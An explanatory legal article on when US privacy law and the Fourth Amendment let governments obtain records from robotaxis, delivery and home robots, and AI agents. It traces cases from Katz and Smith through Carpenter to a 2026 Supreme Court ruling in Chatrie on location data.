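# Government access to data from autonomous vehicles, robots and AI agents: what privacy law limits

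## The recordings, the companies that hold them and the constitutional rule

Self-driving taxis, delivery robots, household robots and AI agents all make records as they work. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user with tools and accounts, such as mail, a browser or payment. The records show where people went, what their homes look like inside and what they asked for. The operator, the company that runs the vehicle fleet, robot service or agent, usually keeps them. Privacy law determines when police, prosecutors and other government bodies may obtain these records and what they must show first. In the United States, the main limit is the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Federal and state statutes add further limits. Canada and the European Union have their own rules for government access.

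Much of the relevant American law comes from cases about telephones and bank accounts. These are closer to cases about autonomous vehicles and robots than they sound, because they also involved a person who used a service and a company that ended up holding evidence. But companies can now hold much more of it. A bank in the 1970s had a customer's cheques and deposit slips, while a robotaxi company can have film of the customer, a log of the route and pictures of everyone on the pavement.

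### What the machines record and how long it lasts

Waymo, the robotaxi company whose parent, Alphabet, also owns Google, describes its data collection in a privacy policy of 25 August 2026. It logs the pick-up point, the drop-off point and the vehicle's route. With the rider's permission, it also collects the phone's precise position during trips and whenever the rider uses the app with location services on. Cameras film the cabin on every trip, but the cabin microphones record only during a voice call with support staff or when the rider switches them on. Outside, the car has radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and 29 cameras, according to Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops*. It also has external microphones to detect sirens, and Waymo says it has safeguards to limit how much human speech they pick up.

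Waymo keeps a rider's name, email address and trip history for as long as the account stays active. It states no retention period for video, but lists purposes for which it may hold information longer, such as resolving disputes, conducting investigations and improving products. People in the United Kingdom who think a Waymo car filmed them can use a request form to ask for about 30 seconds of blurred video if they give the precise place, date and time. The company can evidently find street footage without knowing anyone's name, which is what a detective with a crime scene and no suspect would want.

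Delivery robots vary more in what they record and how long the footage is kept. Serve Robotics' pavement robots, which carry orders for Uber Eats and DoorDash, record video continuously but switch on their microphones only when certain events trigger them, according to the Australian addendum to the company's *Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026. Serve also collects "pedestrian movement patterns". It sets no fixed retention period and lists only factors such as the need to defend claims. Under its May 2025 policy, Starship Technologies, a competitor, deletes recordings on a robot's own drive within 30 days and most images on its servers after 90 days, and it records no sound. Each of its robots has twelve cameras, but the company says that remote staff see only a low-resolution feed that obscures people's identities.

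The typical record from inside the home is a map. iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, collects the floor plan, the names the owner gives to rooms, the existence and type of objects and the robot's movements, according to its November 2024 policy. It stores this data separately from the customer's identity, but describes that kind of separation as reversible. There is no fixed retention period. Owners can stop the robot from sending maps, but deleting the app does not delete them, because they are stored on iRobot's cloud servers, according to its *Imprint® Smart Maps* page. Android Authority's *What to expect next for your Roomba (and its data)* (2026) reported that Picea, iRobot's Chinese manufacturing partner, had taken over the company after a bankruptcy restructuring, and that a US-controlled spin-off called iRobot Safe was to hold the user data. An investigator would therefore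 need to know which company holds the data before serving a demand.

Some vacuum cleaners also take photographs. *What your robot vacuum knows about you*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, reports that some manufacturers said their machines delete pictures of household objects after identifying the objects. Others said they store images on a cloud server if the owner asks to view them in the app.

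NEO, a humanoid household robot from the company 1X, has cameras and microphones, and people outside the house can operate it remotely, according to the OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards. Ynetnews' *NEO* reported that early buyers had to agree to let company employees wearing virtual-reality headsets see into their homes through the robot's cameras, though owners set the hours. 1X's *Privacy Policy* of October 2025 covers website visits and orders but has no terms specific to the robot's video or sound, so buyers cannot learn from it how long 1X keeps video from inside their homes.

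An AI agent may have no camera, and its record consists of the user's instructions and what the agent did in response. OpenAI's current version works in a browser on a remote computer, where it reads pages, fills in forms and can prepare a booking for the user to approve, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. OpenAI does not store the passwords that users type into its secure form, but the remote browser keeps cookies and signed-in sessions until they expire or the user clears them. The conversation stays until the user deletes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons. Files saved from a chat remain after the chat is deleted, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Disconnecting a mailbox or calendar stops future access, but OpenAI keeps the data the agent already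 used in a conversation until the user deletes that conversation.

An earlier OpenAI product, since withdrawn, worked from screenshots of its browser window. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* page, the company kept the screenshots with the conversation and took up to 90 days to remove them after deletion. A screenshot can show far more than the user typed, such as a whole page of a patient's medical portal when the user asked only for a date.

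All of these accounts come from the companies themselves, which revise them. An older Waymo help page, *Cameras inside the car*, said the cabin microphones were active only when someone called support. The 2026 policy says they may also be active when the rider enables them. A lawyer arguing about a recording needs the notice that was in force on the day of the trip.

### A clinic visit and the records it leaves

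Suppose a patient asks an AI agent to book a clinic appointment. The agent checks the patient's calendar, fills in the clinic's web form and, once the patient approves, confirms the time. On the day of the appointment, a robotaxi drives the patient to the clinic, past pedestrians and people going inside, while a robot cleans the patient's home. By noon, these ordinary activities have produced the following records.

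| Record | Holder | Person recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent and its replies | Agent's operator | Patient |
| Calendar entries and mail the agent read | Agent's operator and the mail provider | Patient and the people who wrote to the patient |
| Agent's browser session: pages, form entries, cookies, any screenshots | Agent's operator | Patient |
| Appointment | Clinic | Patient |
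| Pick-up, drop-off, route, times and payment | Robotaxi operator | Patient |
| Phone position during the trip | Robotaxi operator | Patient |
| Cabin video, and sound if the microphones were on | Robotaxi operator | Patient and any companion |
| Street video, lidar and radar data | Robotaxi operator | Bystanders, including others at the clinic door |
| Floor plan, objects and cleaning log | Home robot's operator | Patient and household |
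| Video from a home robot with cameras | Home robot's operator | Patient, household and guests |

A bystander is someone a machine records who is not its user or customer. Bystanders have not agreed to any privacy notice, and most will never know which company has their picture.

Several organizations now have records of the patient's visit to the clinic. The agent's operator has the booking, the robotaxi company has the trip, and the clinic has a record of the patient's arrival. If one of them resists, an investigator can try another, so a strong rule for one record protects the patient less than it appears to if a weaker rule covers another record of the same visit.

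### What the Fourth Amendment requires

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, and it protects people in their "persons, houses, papers, and effects".

A court first asks whether there was a search. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the two tests. Police conduct a search if they obtain information by physically intruding on a protected area, as when an officer enters a house to copy data from a robot, or if they violate an expectation of privacy that the person actually holds and that society accepts as reasonable. They seize property if they meaningfully interfere with someone's possession of it, such as by carrying the robot away. If there was neither a search nor a seizure, the Fourth Amendment does not apply, so police need no warrant under the Constitution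 and no particular reason for wanting the record.

A search must be reasonable. In a criminal investigation, this ordinarily means that police must get a warrant first, with exceptions for consent, emergencies and some other situations. A warrant is a written authorisation from a judge or magistrate who has no part in the investigation. The officer swears to the facts, and the judge or magistrate decides whether they justify the search.

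To get a warrant, police must show probable cause, which is a fair probability that evidence of a crime will be found in the place to be searched. Courts do not require this to be more likely than not, but the facts must connect the crime to the place. If police can show that an assault happened on a certain corner at 9.10 and that a robotaxi was passing, they have a good argument that the car's cameras recorded it. They would have no reason to look at the cabin video just because the same car later dropped someone at a clinic.

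Particularity is the requirement that a warrant describe specifically what officers may search and seize. The people who wrote the Amendment had in mind colonial general warrants, which let officers search almost anywhere they liked. A warrant for street video from one car, on one block, between 9.05 and 9.15, leaves officers little discretion. A warrant for "all data relating to the vehicle" could cover data about every passenger that day.

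Whether the government conducted a search and whether that search was lawful are separate questions, so the government can lose on the first and still win the case. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had conducted a search when they obtained phone location data from Google. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether their warrant was good enough.

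### Katz, Miller and Smith

The expectation-of-privacy test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents suspected Charles Katz of passing on betting information by telephone, so they fixed a listening device to the outside of the public phone booth he used in Los Angeles. Older cases favoured the government, because the device never penetrated the booth and so there was no trespass. The Supreme Court abandoned that approach. It said that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places", and that a man who shuts the door of a booth and pays for his call may assume that he is not broadcasting to the world. The Court accepted that the agents had been careful and had listened only to Katz. A magistrate could well have authorised the surveillance, but the agents had not applied for a warrant.

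In a separate opinion, Justice Harlan stated the idea as a two-part test, which later courts adopted. The person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. The majority had also said that what a person knowingly exposes to the public gets no protection, and the next two cases grew out of that qualification.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating Mitch Miller over an unlicensed whiskey distillery served subpoenas on his two banks, which produced copies of his cheques, deposit slips and statements without telling him. Miller argued that the agents had needed a warrant. The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that the papers were the banks' business records, which Miller neither owned nor possessed, and that cheques are instruments of commerce that pass through many hands, not confidential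 letters. Miller had also given the information to the banks voluntarily, and their employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. In a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the Court said that a depositor "takes the risk, in revealing his affairs to another", that the other will pass the information to the government. The Court added that this holds even if the customer gave the information for a limited purpose and trusted the bank to keep it confidential. On this reasoning, a company's promise of privacy does not by itself create a constitutional right.

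*Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended the rule to data that no person needs to see. A woman in Baltimore was robbed and then got threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. Police suspected Michael Lee Smith. At their request, and without a warrant, the telephone company installed a pen register at its offices to record the numbers dialled from Smith's home. It soon recorded a call to the victim. The Court held that this was not a search. It distinguished *Katz* because a pen register captures numbers but not conversations, and it reasoned that callers know the company receives the numbers, since it uses them to connect calls and prints some of them on the bill. Smith argued that a machine had handled his call and no operator had heard anything. The majority answered that switching equipment was only the modern counterpart of the operator, and that automation made no constitutional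 difference.

Together the two decisions established the third-party doctrine, under which a person keeps no Fourth Amendment protection in information voluntarily given to someone else. Justice Marshall raised an objection in his *Smith* dissent that remains persuasive. He argued that people can accept a risk only if they have some choice about it, and that hardly anyone could live or work without a telephone.

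If courts applied the doctrine in full to the clinic visit, most of the data in the table would lose constitutional protection, because the patient told the agent's operator about the appointment and told the robotaxi company where to go. Under *Smith*, it would not matter that only software read the request. But *Smith* also rested on the difference between the content of a communication and non-content data about it, such as numbers and times, and a long conversation with an agent looks much more like the phone call in *Katz* than like a list of dialled numbers. The doctrine also fits bystanders badly, because they handed nothing to anyone; the government's better argument against them is that they were in public view. Since *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court has refused to apply the doctrine to phone location records, and *Chatrie* extended that line of cases.

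### How a government gets the record

A subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony. Prosecutors, grand juries and many agencies can issue one without a judge's approval, and the main requirement is that the material be relevant to a proper inquiry. The company can ask a court to quash or narrow the demand, but the customer often cannot in practice, because no one has told them about it. Miller's banks received subpoenas. Serve Robotics also received one after it reported an attempted theft of one of its robots in Hollywood, and it turned over the robot's video, 404 Media reported.

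A warrant is a court order that requires probable cause and particularity. Many other court orders fall between a warrant and a subpoena, and they may require much less than probable cause. In *Carpenter*, investigators obtained 127 days of a man's phone location records with a judge's order under the Stored Communications Act, a federal statute on data held by communications companies. That order required only reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an investigation. The Supreme Court found it inadequate because it was not a warrant.

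A court order in a civil case can preserve data that police may later seek. In 2025 a federal court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI had to explain to users how this affected its usual 30-day deletion period. The order did not give police access to the chats, but it kept conversations that users had tried to delete, so a later warrant could reach them.

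Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, has said that the company will challenge, limit or reject requests for footage that come without valid legal process, such as a warrant or court order. Techdirt reported this under a headline about telling police to get a warrant, but correctly noted that many court orders lack a warrant's protections. How well Waymo's promise protects a rider's cabin video therefore depends on which kinds of order the company would accept.

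Governments can also obtain records without compelling anyone. They can buy them, as US agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers, or a company can volunteer them. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that Waymo disabled a car and alerted police to its passengers, two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a company that acts entirely on its own initiative.

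Finally, police can get data directly from the device, without involving the operator. In a vandalism case that the Congressional Research Service describes, officers seized a suspect's phone and, according to police, he gave them the passcode and his consent. They found conversations in which he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. Without consent, police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even one they have lawfully taken from a person under arrest. With robots, the device can matter more than the server. Starship uploads only selected parts of what its robots film, so for a few weeks the rest may exist only on a drive inside the robot.

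### The questions in order

For any record in the table, a judge can ask the questions below in order. Answering "no" to the first question does not settle the case, because a legislature may require a warrant even where the Constitution does not.

1. Did the government conduct a search when it obtained the record? The answer may differ for the trip log, the cabin video, the street video, the map of the home and the conversation with the agent.
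2. Does a federal or state statute require more than the Constitution does, or forbid the company to disclose the record?
3. If police had a warrant, did it rest on probable cause and describe the data with particularity, and is the person who objects someone whose own rights the search affected?
4. If the company volunteered, reported or sold the record, was it acting for itself or for the government?

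## Whether obtaining location records is a search

The Supreme Court has given more guidance on location records than on anything else these machines collect. In 1983 it found that officers did not conduct a search when they used a hidden radio transmitter to follow a car. In 2026 it found that police did conduct a search when they obtained two hours of a phone's past positions from Google. Three decisions in between explain much of the change. The Court has overruled none of the five, so lawyers still have to work out which of them a new kind of record resembles.

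### Beepers on the road and in the house

The manufacturer 3M told a Minnesota narcotics investigator that a former employee, Tristan Armstrong, had been stealing chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Officers saw that Armstrong was now buying similar chemicals from a supplier in Minneapolis. With the supplier's consent, they hid a beeper (a battery-powered radio transmitter) in a five-gallon container of chloroform, which the supplier sold to Armstrong. They followed the container to the house of an associate, Darryl Petschen, and kept following as Petschen's car carried it into Wisconsin. When Petschen began driving evasively, the officers stopped watching him, and they lost the signal at about the same time. About an hour later, a monitor in a helicopter picked it up at a secluded cabin owned by the third suspect, Knotts. The officers watched the cabin for three days, got a warrant and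 found a drug laboratory.

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police did not conduct a search when they used a beeper to track a car on public roads. The Court reasoned that anyone driving on public roads shows onlookers which roads he takes, where he stops and where he finally turns off. Officers could have learned all of this by watching, and the Constitution did not stop them from using a beeper to help. Without the beeper, the officers would not have found the cabin where the driver went, because they had lost sight of the car. The Court thought this made no difference, since a police car following at a distance could have seen him arrive.

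Knotts warned that a ruling for the government would permit round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen without a judge's knowledge. The Court replied that if police ever adopted such "dragnet-type" practices, it could consider then whether different principles applied. It also saw no indication that the officers had used the beeper to learn about the inside of the cabin.

The next case did concern the inside of a house. Drug Enforcement Administration agents learned that James Karo and two other men had ordered 50 gallons of ether from an informant, who said they wanted it to extract cocaine from imported clothing. The agents put a beeper in one of the cans. They tracked it for more than four months, through several houses and two storage facilities, to a rented house in Taos, New Mexico. They feared being detected there, so they kept their distance and used the beeper to check that the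 can was still inside.

In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that monitoring a beeper inside a private house was a search. The agents learned from the signal that a particular object was in a particular house at a particular time, which they could not have observed from outside. The government objected that officers cannot know in advance whether a beeper will end up indoors, so they would have to get a warrant every time. The Court did not find that a compelling reason to drop the warrant requirement.

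The Court judged the other stages of the can's journey separately. Handing Karo the can was not a search, because an unmonitored beeper conveys no information and creates only the potential for an invasion of privacy. Tracing the can to the second storage facility was not a search either, since the signal identified the building but not the locker. Tracking the truck on the highway was lawful under *Knotts*. Even the evidence from the house remained admissible, because the agents had enough other facts to justify their warrant. The justices would later disagree about whether courts can divide a set of phone records the way *Karo* divided one long operation into separate acts.

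### GPS and the phone company's records

In *Jones*, police attached a GPS tracker to the underside of a suspect's car and monitored the car's movements for 28 days. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Jones v. United States* (2012), they had a warrant, but it covered only the District of Columbia, and they installed the tracker in Maryland, a day late. At trial, prosecutors used the car's trips to a stash house to tie Jones to a drug conspiracy, and he received a life sentence.

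In *US v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that there had been a search, but they disagreed about why. Justice Scalia, writing for a majority, relied on trespass because police had physically intruded on private property, the car, to gather information. He wrote that *Katz* had added the expectation-of-privacy test to this older rule without replacing it. The trespass was enough to decide the case, so the majority did not decide whether GPS tracking also violates an expectation of privacy, as Welty explained in *The Supreme Court on GPS Tracking*.

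Five justices answered that question anyway, in separate opinions. Justice Alito and three others thought that four weeks of tracking violated Jones's reasonable expectations, because nobody had expected police to record a car's every movement for so long. Reason's *SCOTUS Rules That GPS Tracking Is a 'Search'* quotes Alito's concession that "relatively short-term monitoring" on public streets was different. Justice Sotomayor joined the trespass majority but agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, and added that even short-term tracking can expose a person's political, religious and sexual associations.

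Alito also identified a gap in the trespass theory that matters for robotaxis. If the government required or persuaded carmakers to build a tracker into every car, police would never need to touch anyone's property, and the majority's rule would give no protection, he wrote, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Rules Attaching GPS Device to Car Is a Search*. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones* likewise found little guidance in the decision for GPS that comes with the car. A robotaxi passenger has very little basis for a trespass argument, because the passenger does not own the car and the operator installed its sensors before the passenger got in.

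Six years later, the Court took up the expectation-of-privacy question in a case without any trespass. Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack stores asked the phone companies of a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, for his cell-site location information (CSLI), the record of which cell sites a phone connected to and when. MetroPCS produced 127 days of records. Prosecutors asked Sprint for seven days and got two, from when the phone was roaming in north-eastern Ohio, according to the UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Together the companies supplied 12,898 location points.

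The U.S. Supreme Court (2018) held that obtaining seven days of cell-site location information (CSLI) was a search, and left open whether a shorter period would be one. It started from the view of the five justices in *Jones* that, before digital records, following someone for weeks was so difficult and costly that people could reasonably expect police not to do it. The Court added that tracking a phone reveals more than tracking a car, because people take their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Phone companies also store records for everyone, so police can pick a suspect today and find out where that person was months ago.

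In *Carpenter*, the government relied mainly on the third-party doctrine, since Carpenter's phone companies held the records. The Court refused to apply it for two reasons. First, a long record of someone's movements reveals far more than a list of dialled numbers or a bundle of cheques. Second, phone users do not share their location in the ordinary sense of the word, because they can hardly live without a phone and the phone creates the record without any further action by them. The Court called its decision narrow, did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, and declined to consider requests for every phone in an area.

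That left lower courts to decide how to treat shorter periods and other companies' data, and they disagreed. A divided panel of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that obtaining two hours of location data from Google was not a search under *Carpenter*. When the full court reheard the case, its judges split seven to seven on that question.

### Two hours from Google

That case was *Chatrie*. On 20 May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 and left on foot. Police had no suspect, but the man had appeared to be talking on a phone as he approached. They obtained a geofence warrant, which set out a three-step process for Google to pick out phones near the building and eventually name some of their users. One was Okello Chatrie. Police received two hours of his Location History, Google's log of a phone's position about every two minutes. It showed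 him arriving about ten minutes before the robbery and heading for a residential area straight after.

The government argued that the officers had not needed their warrant because obtaining the data was not a search. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument on 29 June 2026. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for his own reasons. Kagan found Location History more intrusive in nearly every respect than the records in *Carpenter*.

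| | CSLI in *Carpenter* | Location History in *Chatrie* |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | A sector of one-eighth to four square miles | About 20 metres |
| Fixes per day | 101 on average | About 720 |
| Height | None | An estimate that can show the floor of a building |
| Who consults the record | The phone company | Google and the user |
| Period police obtained | Up to 127 days | Two hours |

A circle with a radius of 20 metres covers about 1,250 square metres, and the smallest sector in Carpenter was more than 250 times as large. With the estimate of height, police may be able to tell a visit to a doctor on the first floor from a visit to a flat on the tenth.

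The government had a better argument about the quantity of data. A day of Location History contains about as many location points as a week of the cell-site records in Carpenter, but the two hours at issue in Chatrie contain only about 60. If the number of points determined whether obtaining the records was a search, Chatrie would probably have lost.

Kagan relied instead on what the database allowed police to do. In *Carpenter*, police had a suspect and wanted to know where he had been, while in *Chatrie* they started with a place and wanted to know who had been there. Google's records let them find out who had been at any place, including a protest march or a private home, without having decided beforehand to watch it. Earlier police forces could not have done this, however many officers they had.

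Kagan added that Location History belongs more to the user than CSLI does. Hardly anyone knows that a phone company keeps CSLI, let alone tries to look it up. Google's users could edit their Location History, and they consulted it to find a restaurant they had liked or check when they last visited a friend's house. Kagan compared it to a personal journal, and to the emails, photographs and calendars that people keep on Google's servers and still consider theirs.

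### The case for a grace period

The government argued that obtaining a few hours of location data should not count as a search, because so short a record reveals little about someone's life. It gave the example of a single stop at a doctor's office, which does not by itself disclose the reason for the visit. The majority thought this was wrong about what people want to keep private. A single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer can be revealing enough, and police can start from one of those addresses and see who visits. The patient in the clinic example makes such a trip, and under the government's rule the Constitution would not have required police to get a warrant for the phone's record of that morning.

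The majority also denied that a search requires some minimum amount of information. It relied on *Kyllo v. United States*, a 2001 decision about officers who measured the heat coming from a house. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In *Katz*, the FBI's recordings lasted only 18 minutes. A time limit would also be awkward to administer. If it were six hours, it would be unclear whether an officer could ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12.30 to 6.30 p.m., or whether federal and state investigators of the same crime would each get six hours.

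Problems of that kind are not fatal, because courts draw arbitrary lines fairly often, and *Carpenter* came close to drawing one at seven days. Kagan's better argument was about how police choose the data. Officers who tail a suspect do not know when he will do something incriminating, so they may have to follow him for weeks, and the length of the surveillance is a fair measure of how much they intrude. But officers with access to a database already know when the crime happened and can ask for just those hours, so a short request is convenient for them and does not limit their power.

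The majority and the dissenters disagree mainly about whether the size of a search depends on the data police took or on the whole store of data they could take it from. Chatrie's two hours of location data look minor under the first view, but the number of hours hardly matters under the second.

The government also relied on *Knotts*, where the tracking had lasted for hours. Kagan answered that the *Knotts* Court had limited its ruling to a crude beeper and had expressly left open the question of more powerful surveillance. The beeper had also revealed only a journey on public roads, while a phone's record continues indoors. At oral argument, the government conceded that tracking someone into a private residence would "probably" be a search, even for two hours, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that whether a search is lawful cannot depend on what it finds, because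 officers have to know beforehand whether they need a warrant.

That answer is somewhat inconsistent with *Karo*, where the Court approved the highway tracking and objected only to the monitoring indoors. But there is a practical reason to treat stored records differently. An agent with a beeper can switch off the receiver when the can goes into a house, whereas police who demand two hours of stored data get the whole period before they know where the phone went.

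### Whether users chose to share

The government argued that Chatrie's case differed from Carpenter's because Chatrie had turned on Location History, whereas Carpenter could have avoided creating CSLI only by giving up his phone. Only about a third of Google's account holders used Location History, so people could evidently manage without it. On this view, Chatrie had voluntarily given Google his location data, as Miller had given his bank deposit slips, so the third-party doctrine applied.

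The majority answered in part that Google asked people to agree when they set up an account and again when they set up various apps, and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often it would log their position, how precise the log would be or that the government might get it. The majority also thought the one-third figure was probably too low, because it appeared to include account holders in countries such as China, where collecting Location History is illegal.

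Kagan went on to reject the government's approach altogether. Otherwise, another company could have avoided her reasoning by writing a clearer notice. Almost everything people do on a smartphone involves choosing to use a company's service, and the company stores the result, as when they send an email, upload a photograph or add an appointment to a calendar. A rule that protected only the data from carrying a switched-on phone would leave out everything people have smartphones for. Courts also could not sensibly decide the question by counting how many people use a feature. The government's lawyer suggested that the case would be "much closer" if 80 per cent of active account holders had enabled the feature, but that leaves unclear what would happen at 60 per cent, or when a popular app falls out of fashion.

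Kagan concluded that people do not share private information with a company, in the sense that matters, "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". This language is broad, and Justice Gorsuch wondered in his own opinion whether the Court meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial". But Kagan tied the sentence to phones, so it does not obviously cover a service that people use other than through a phone, or data that a company's own machine collects about its customers.

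### Gorsuch and the user's "effects"

Gorsuch would have reached the same result without asking about expectations of privacy. He considers the *Katz* test unworkable because judges have never settled whether it depends on what people actually expect or what they ought to be able to expect. He also found its application here hard to follow. He questioned why obtaining two hours of location data from Google was a search when an officer could have tailed Chatrie for the same two hours without conducting one. He also questioned why Chatrie had not "truly shared" his location when bank customers are considered to have shared their records.

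Gorsuch began instead with the words of the Fourth Amendment, which protects a person's "effects". When the amendment was adopted, that word meant personal property of almost any kind. Gorsuch therefore asked whether the location data was Chatrie's property, and found the answer largely in Google's terms. Google called it "your" information, let users review, edit, export and delete it, and promised to protect it from unauthorised access. Ownership consists mostly of the power to use a thing, dispose of it and keep others away from it. Virginia law also describes computer data as property and lets people sue over certain interference with it. Gorsuch cited a brief in which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted more than half the states as treating data similarly.

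Gorsuch reasoned that Google's rights in the data did not defeat Chatrie's. A tenant can object to a search of a house that someone else owns, and a driver who gives a valet the keys to park a car still owns the car. In his view there had been a search, because the government made Google look through Chatrie's data and then looked through it itself.

This reasoning depends heavily on the contract. It would protect a rider or robot owner whose operator promises them control over the data, but it might do little if the contract reserves the records to the operator. The majority, by contrast, did not treat the user's choices in a settings menu as decisive. No other justice joined Gorsuch, but Kagan agreed in a footnote that property rights often inform what people can reasonably regard as private.

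### The dissents

Only two of the three dissenting justices argued that there had been no search. Justice Thomas joined only the part of Justice Alito's opinion in which Alito said the Court should not have taken the case. Justice Barrett agreed with Alito's reading of the Court's precedents since *Katz*, including *Carpenter*, and wrote briefly that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* itself. She thought Chatrie could not reasonably expect this data to stay private, because it showed where he had gone in public and he had chosen to let Google have it.

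The argument both of them accepted begins with *Miller*, where the bank had done business with its customer, not just stored his papers. Similarly, Google provided a service and, in exchange, used Chatrie's location for purposes such as advertising. It also told users that it might share their location information with law enforcement. To escape the third-party doctrine, Chatrie had to show that his case fell under *Carpenter*, and Alito thought the facts were much weaker in three ways.

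The most obvious difference was duration. *Carpenter* concerned a record of all of a person's movements over a week or more, which the Court had contrasted with a "brief stretch". Alito admitted that the exact line between the two might be hard to draw, but thought two hours was plainly on the short side. His own opinion in *Jones*, on which *Carpenter* had relied, supported him because it had distinguished long-term from short-term tracking.

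The location also mattered. Police had drawn their circle around a credit union, where people have little expectation of privacy in their presence or their business. The circle also included a church, but Chatrie had claimed no privacy there and could not object on behalf of people who might. Some people could have gone somewhere private in the hour before or after. Alito thought a court should handle that as the Court had in *Karo*, by excluding the data from the private place and keeping the rest.

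Alito's last distinction was that Location History was optional. Most account holders used their phones without it. A phone generates CSLI, by contrast, whenever someone calls, texts or goes online, so the only way to avoid it is to stop using the phone for those things.

The majority answered the dissenters' point about place well, because the second batch of data extended beyond the circle and showed people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital. Its answer on duration holds only if the size of the database matters more than the amount of data taken from it. On choice, the dissenters make the stronger comparison with *Carpenter*, since turning on an optional feature is plainly more voluntary than having a working phone. The majority could overcome that argument only by deciding that such choices should not count for much.

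Alito also argued, without support from any other justice, that Chatrie would have lost under the law of the country's first century. In his example, Chatrie signs a contract that lets a travel agency keep a detailed record of his road trips and use it to develop its business, in exchange for advice on where to go. If a grand jury had subpoenaed that record, Chatrie could not have objected, because courts did not regard an order to produce documents as a search and the Fourth Amendment did not give anyone rights in another person's papers.

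Alito added that even if Chatrie owned the Location History files, police never received them. Google used the files to make a spreadsheet of where certain phones had been, and in Alito's view nobody owns historical facts about his own movements. He reasoned that if Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, police could have asked its proofreader whether Chatrie had been at the credit union.

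The travel agency is a useful comparison because it involves the same exchange of information for a service, without the technology. But a traveller knows what he is telling the agency, while Google logged Chatrie's phone every two minutes whether he was using it or not. The point about facts is rather too broad, because if extracting information from a file is never a search of the file, police could have someone else read a suspect's diary and write them a summary. Gorsuch answered that the government conducts a search when it makes a private party look on its behalf.

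Alito's objection about bank records is harder to answer. Card payments can show which clinics, churches and bars a person goes to, and living without a card is not much easier than living without a phone. Yet *Miller* remains good law, so the Constitution does not require police to get a warrant for bank records. The majority did not explain why location records should still be treated differently, beyond repeating the Court's view in *Carpenter* that location is more revealing. In the clinic example, the Constitution now protects the phone's position outside the building, but probably not the record of a card payment to the clinic at the same hour.

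### How far the ruling reaches

The Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain stored location information about a person's phone from a company, even if the period is short and even though the company holds the data. The case involved only Location History, but the Court stated the rule for "historical cell phone" location information, including CSLI. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a post on the University of North Carolina's blog NC Criminal Law, applied the rule to the Starbucks app, which collects customers' precise location and sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep it. Police who obtained that data from Starbucks would apparently be conducting a search. The same should be true of the phone positions that a robotaxi app collects. The rule's reach beyond Location History matters because Google has since moved that data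 onto users' devices and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for it.

The Court distinguished *Knotts* but left it in place, so officers may still follow a car down a public road. It also left the exception for emergencies in place, so a geofence search without a warrant may still be lawful when police cannot reasonably wait for one. *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data* (Crocker and Lynch, 2026) goes further than the Court did, describing even short-term surveillance of people's movements in the physical world as a search. It was written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had supported Chatrie in the case.

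Other passages in Kagan's opinion are dicta, remarks that were not needed to decide the case and do not bind lower courts. The most important is the comparison with emails, photographs and calendars. No one had asked the Court whether police need a warrant for a calendar on Google's servers, but a lower court would probably hesitate to ignore so strong a hint. Alito listed Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments as data that the third-party doctrine still covers, and predicted that the protection would spread to them. NC Criminal Law also wrote that *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information, including the search terms people type. Despite these forecasts, a judge could still rule either way.

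### What a court will ask about a new record

For anything other than a phone's location, a court has to reason from what the justices found important in the Supreme Court's location cases. The Supreme Court has said it has no fixed test for when an expectation of privacy is reasonable, only "guideposts". A court can draw five questions from those cases.

| Question | An answer that suggests a search | An answer that suggests none |
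|---|---|---|
| How revealing is the record? | It places a person within metres, every few minutes | It lists dialled numbers |
| Can police look back in time? | The company stored everyone's data before police suspected anyone | Officers had to plant a beeper before the journey |
| How far does it follow someone into private places? | It continues into homes and doctors' offices | It covers only public roads |
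| Did the person truly share it? | Ordinary use of a phone creates it automatically | The customer gave the bank a deposit slip |
| Does the person regard it as their own? | The user consults, edits and deletes it | The company keeps it for its own business |

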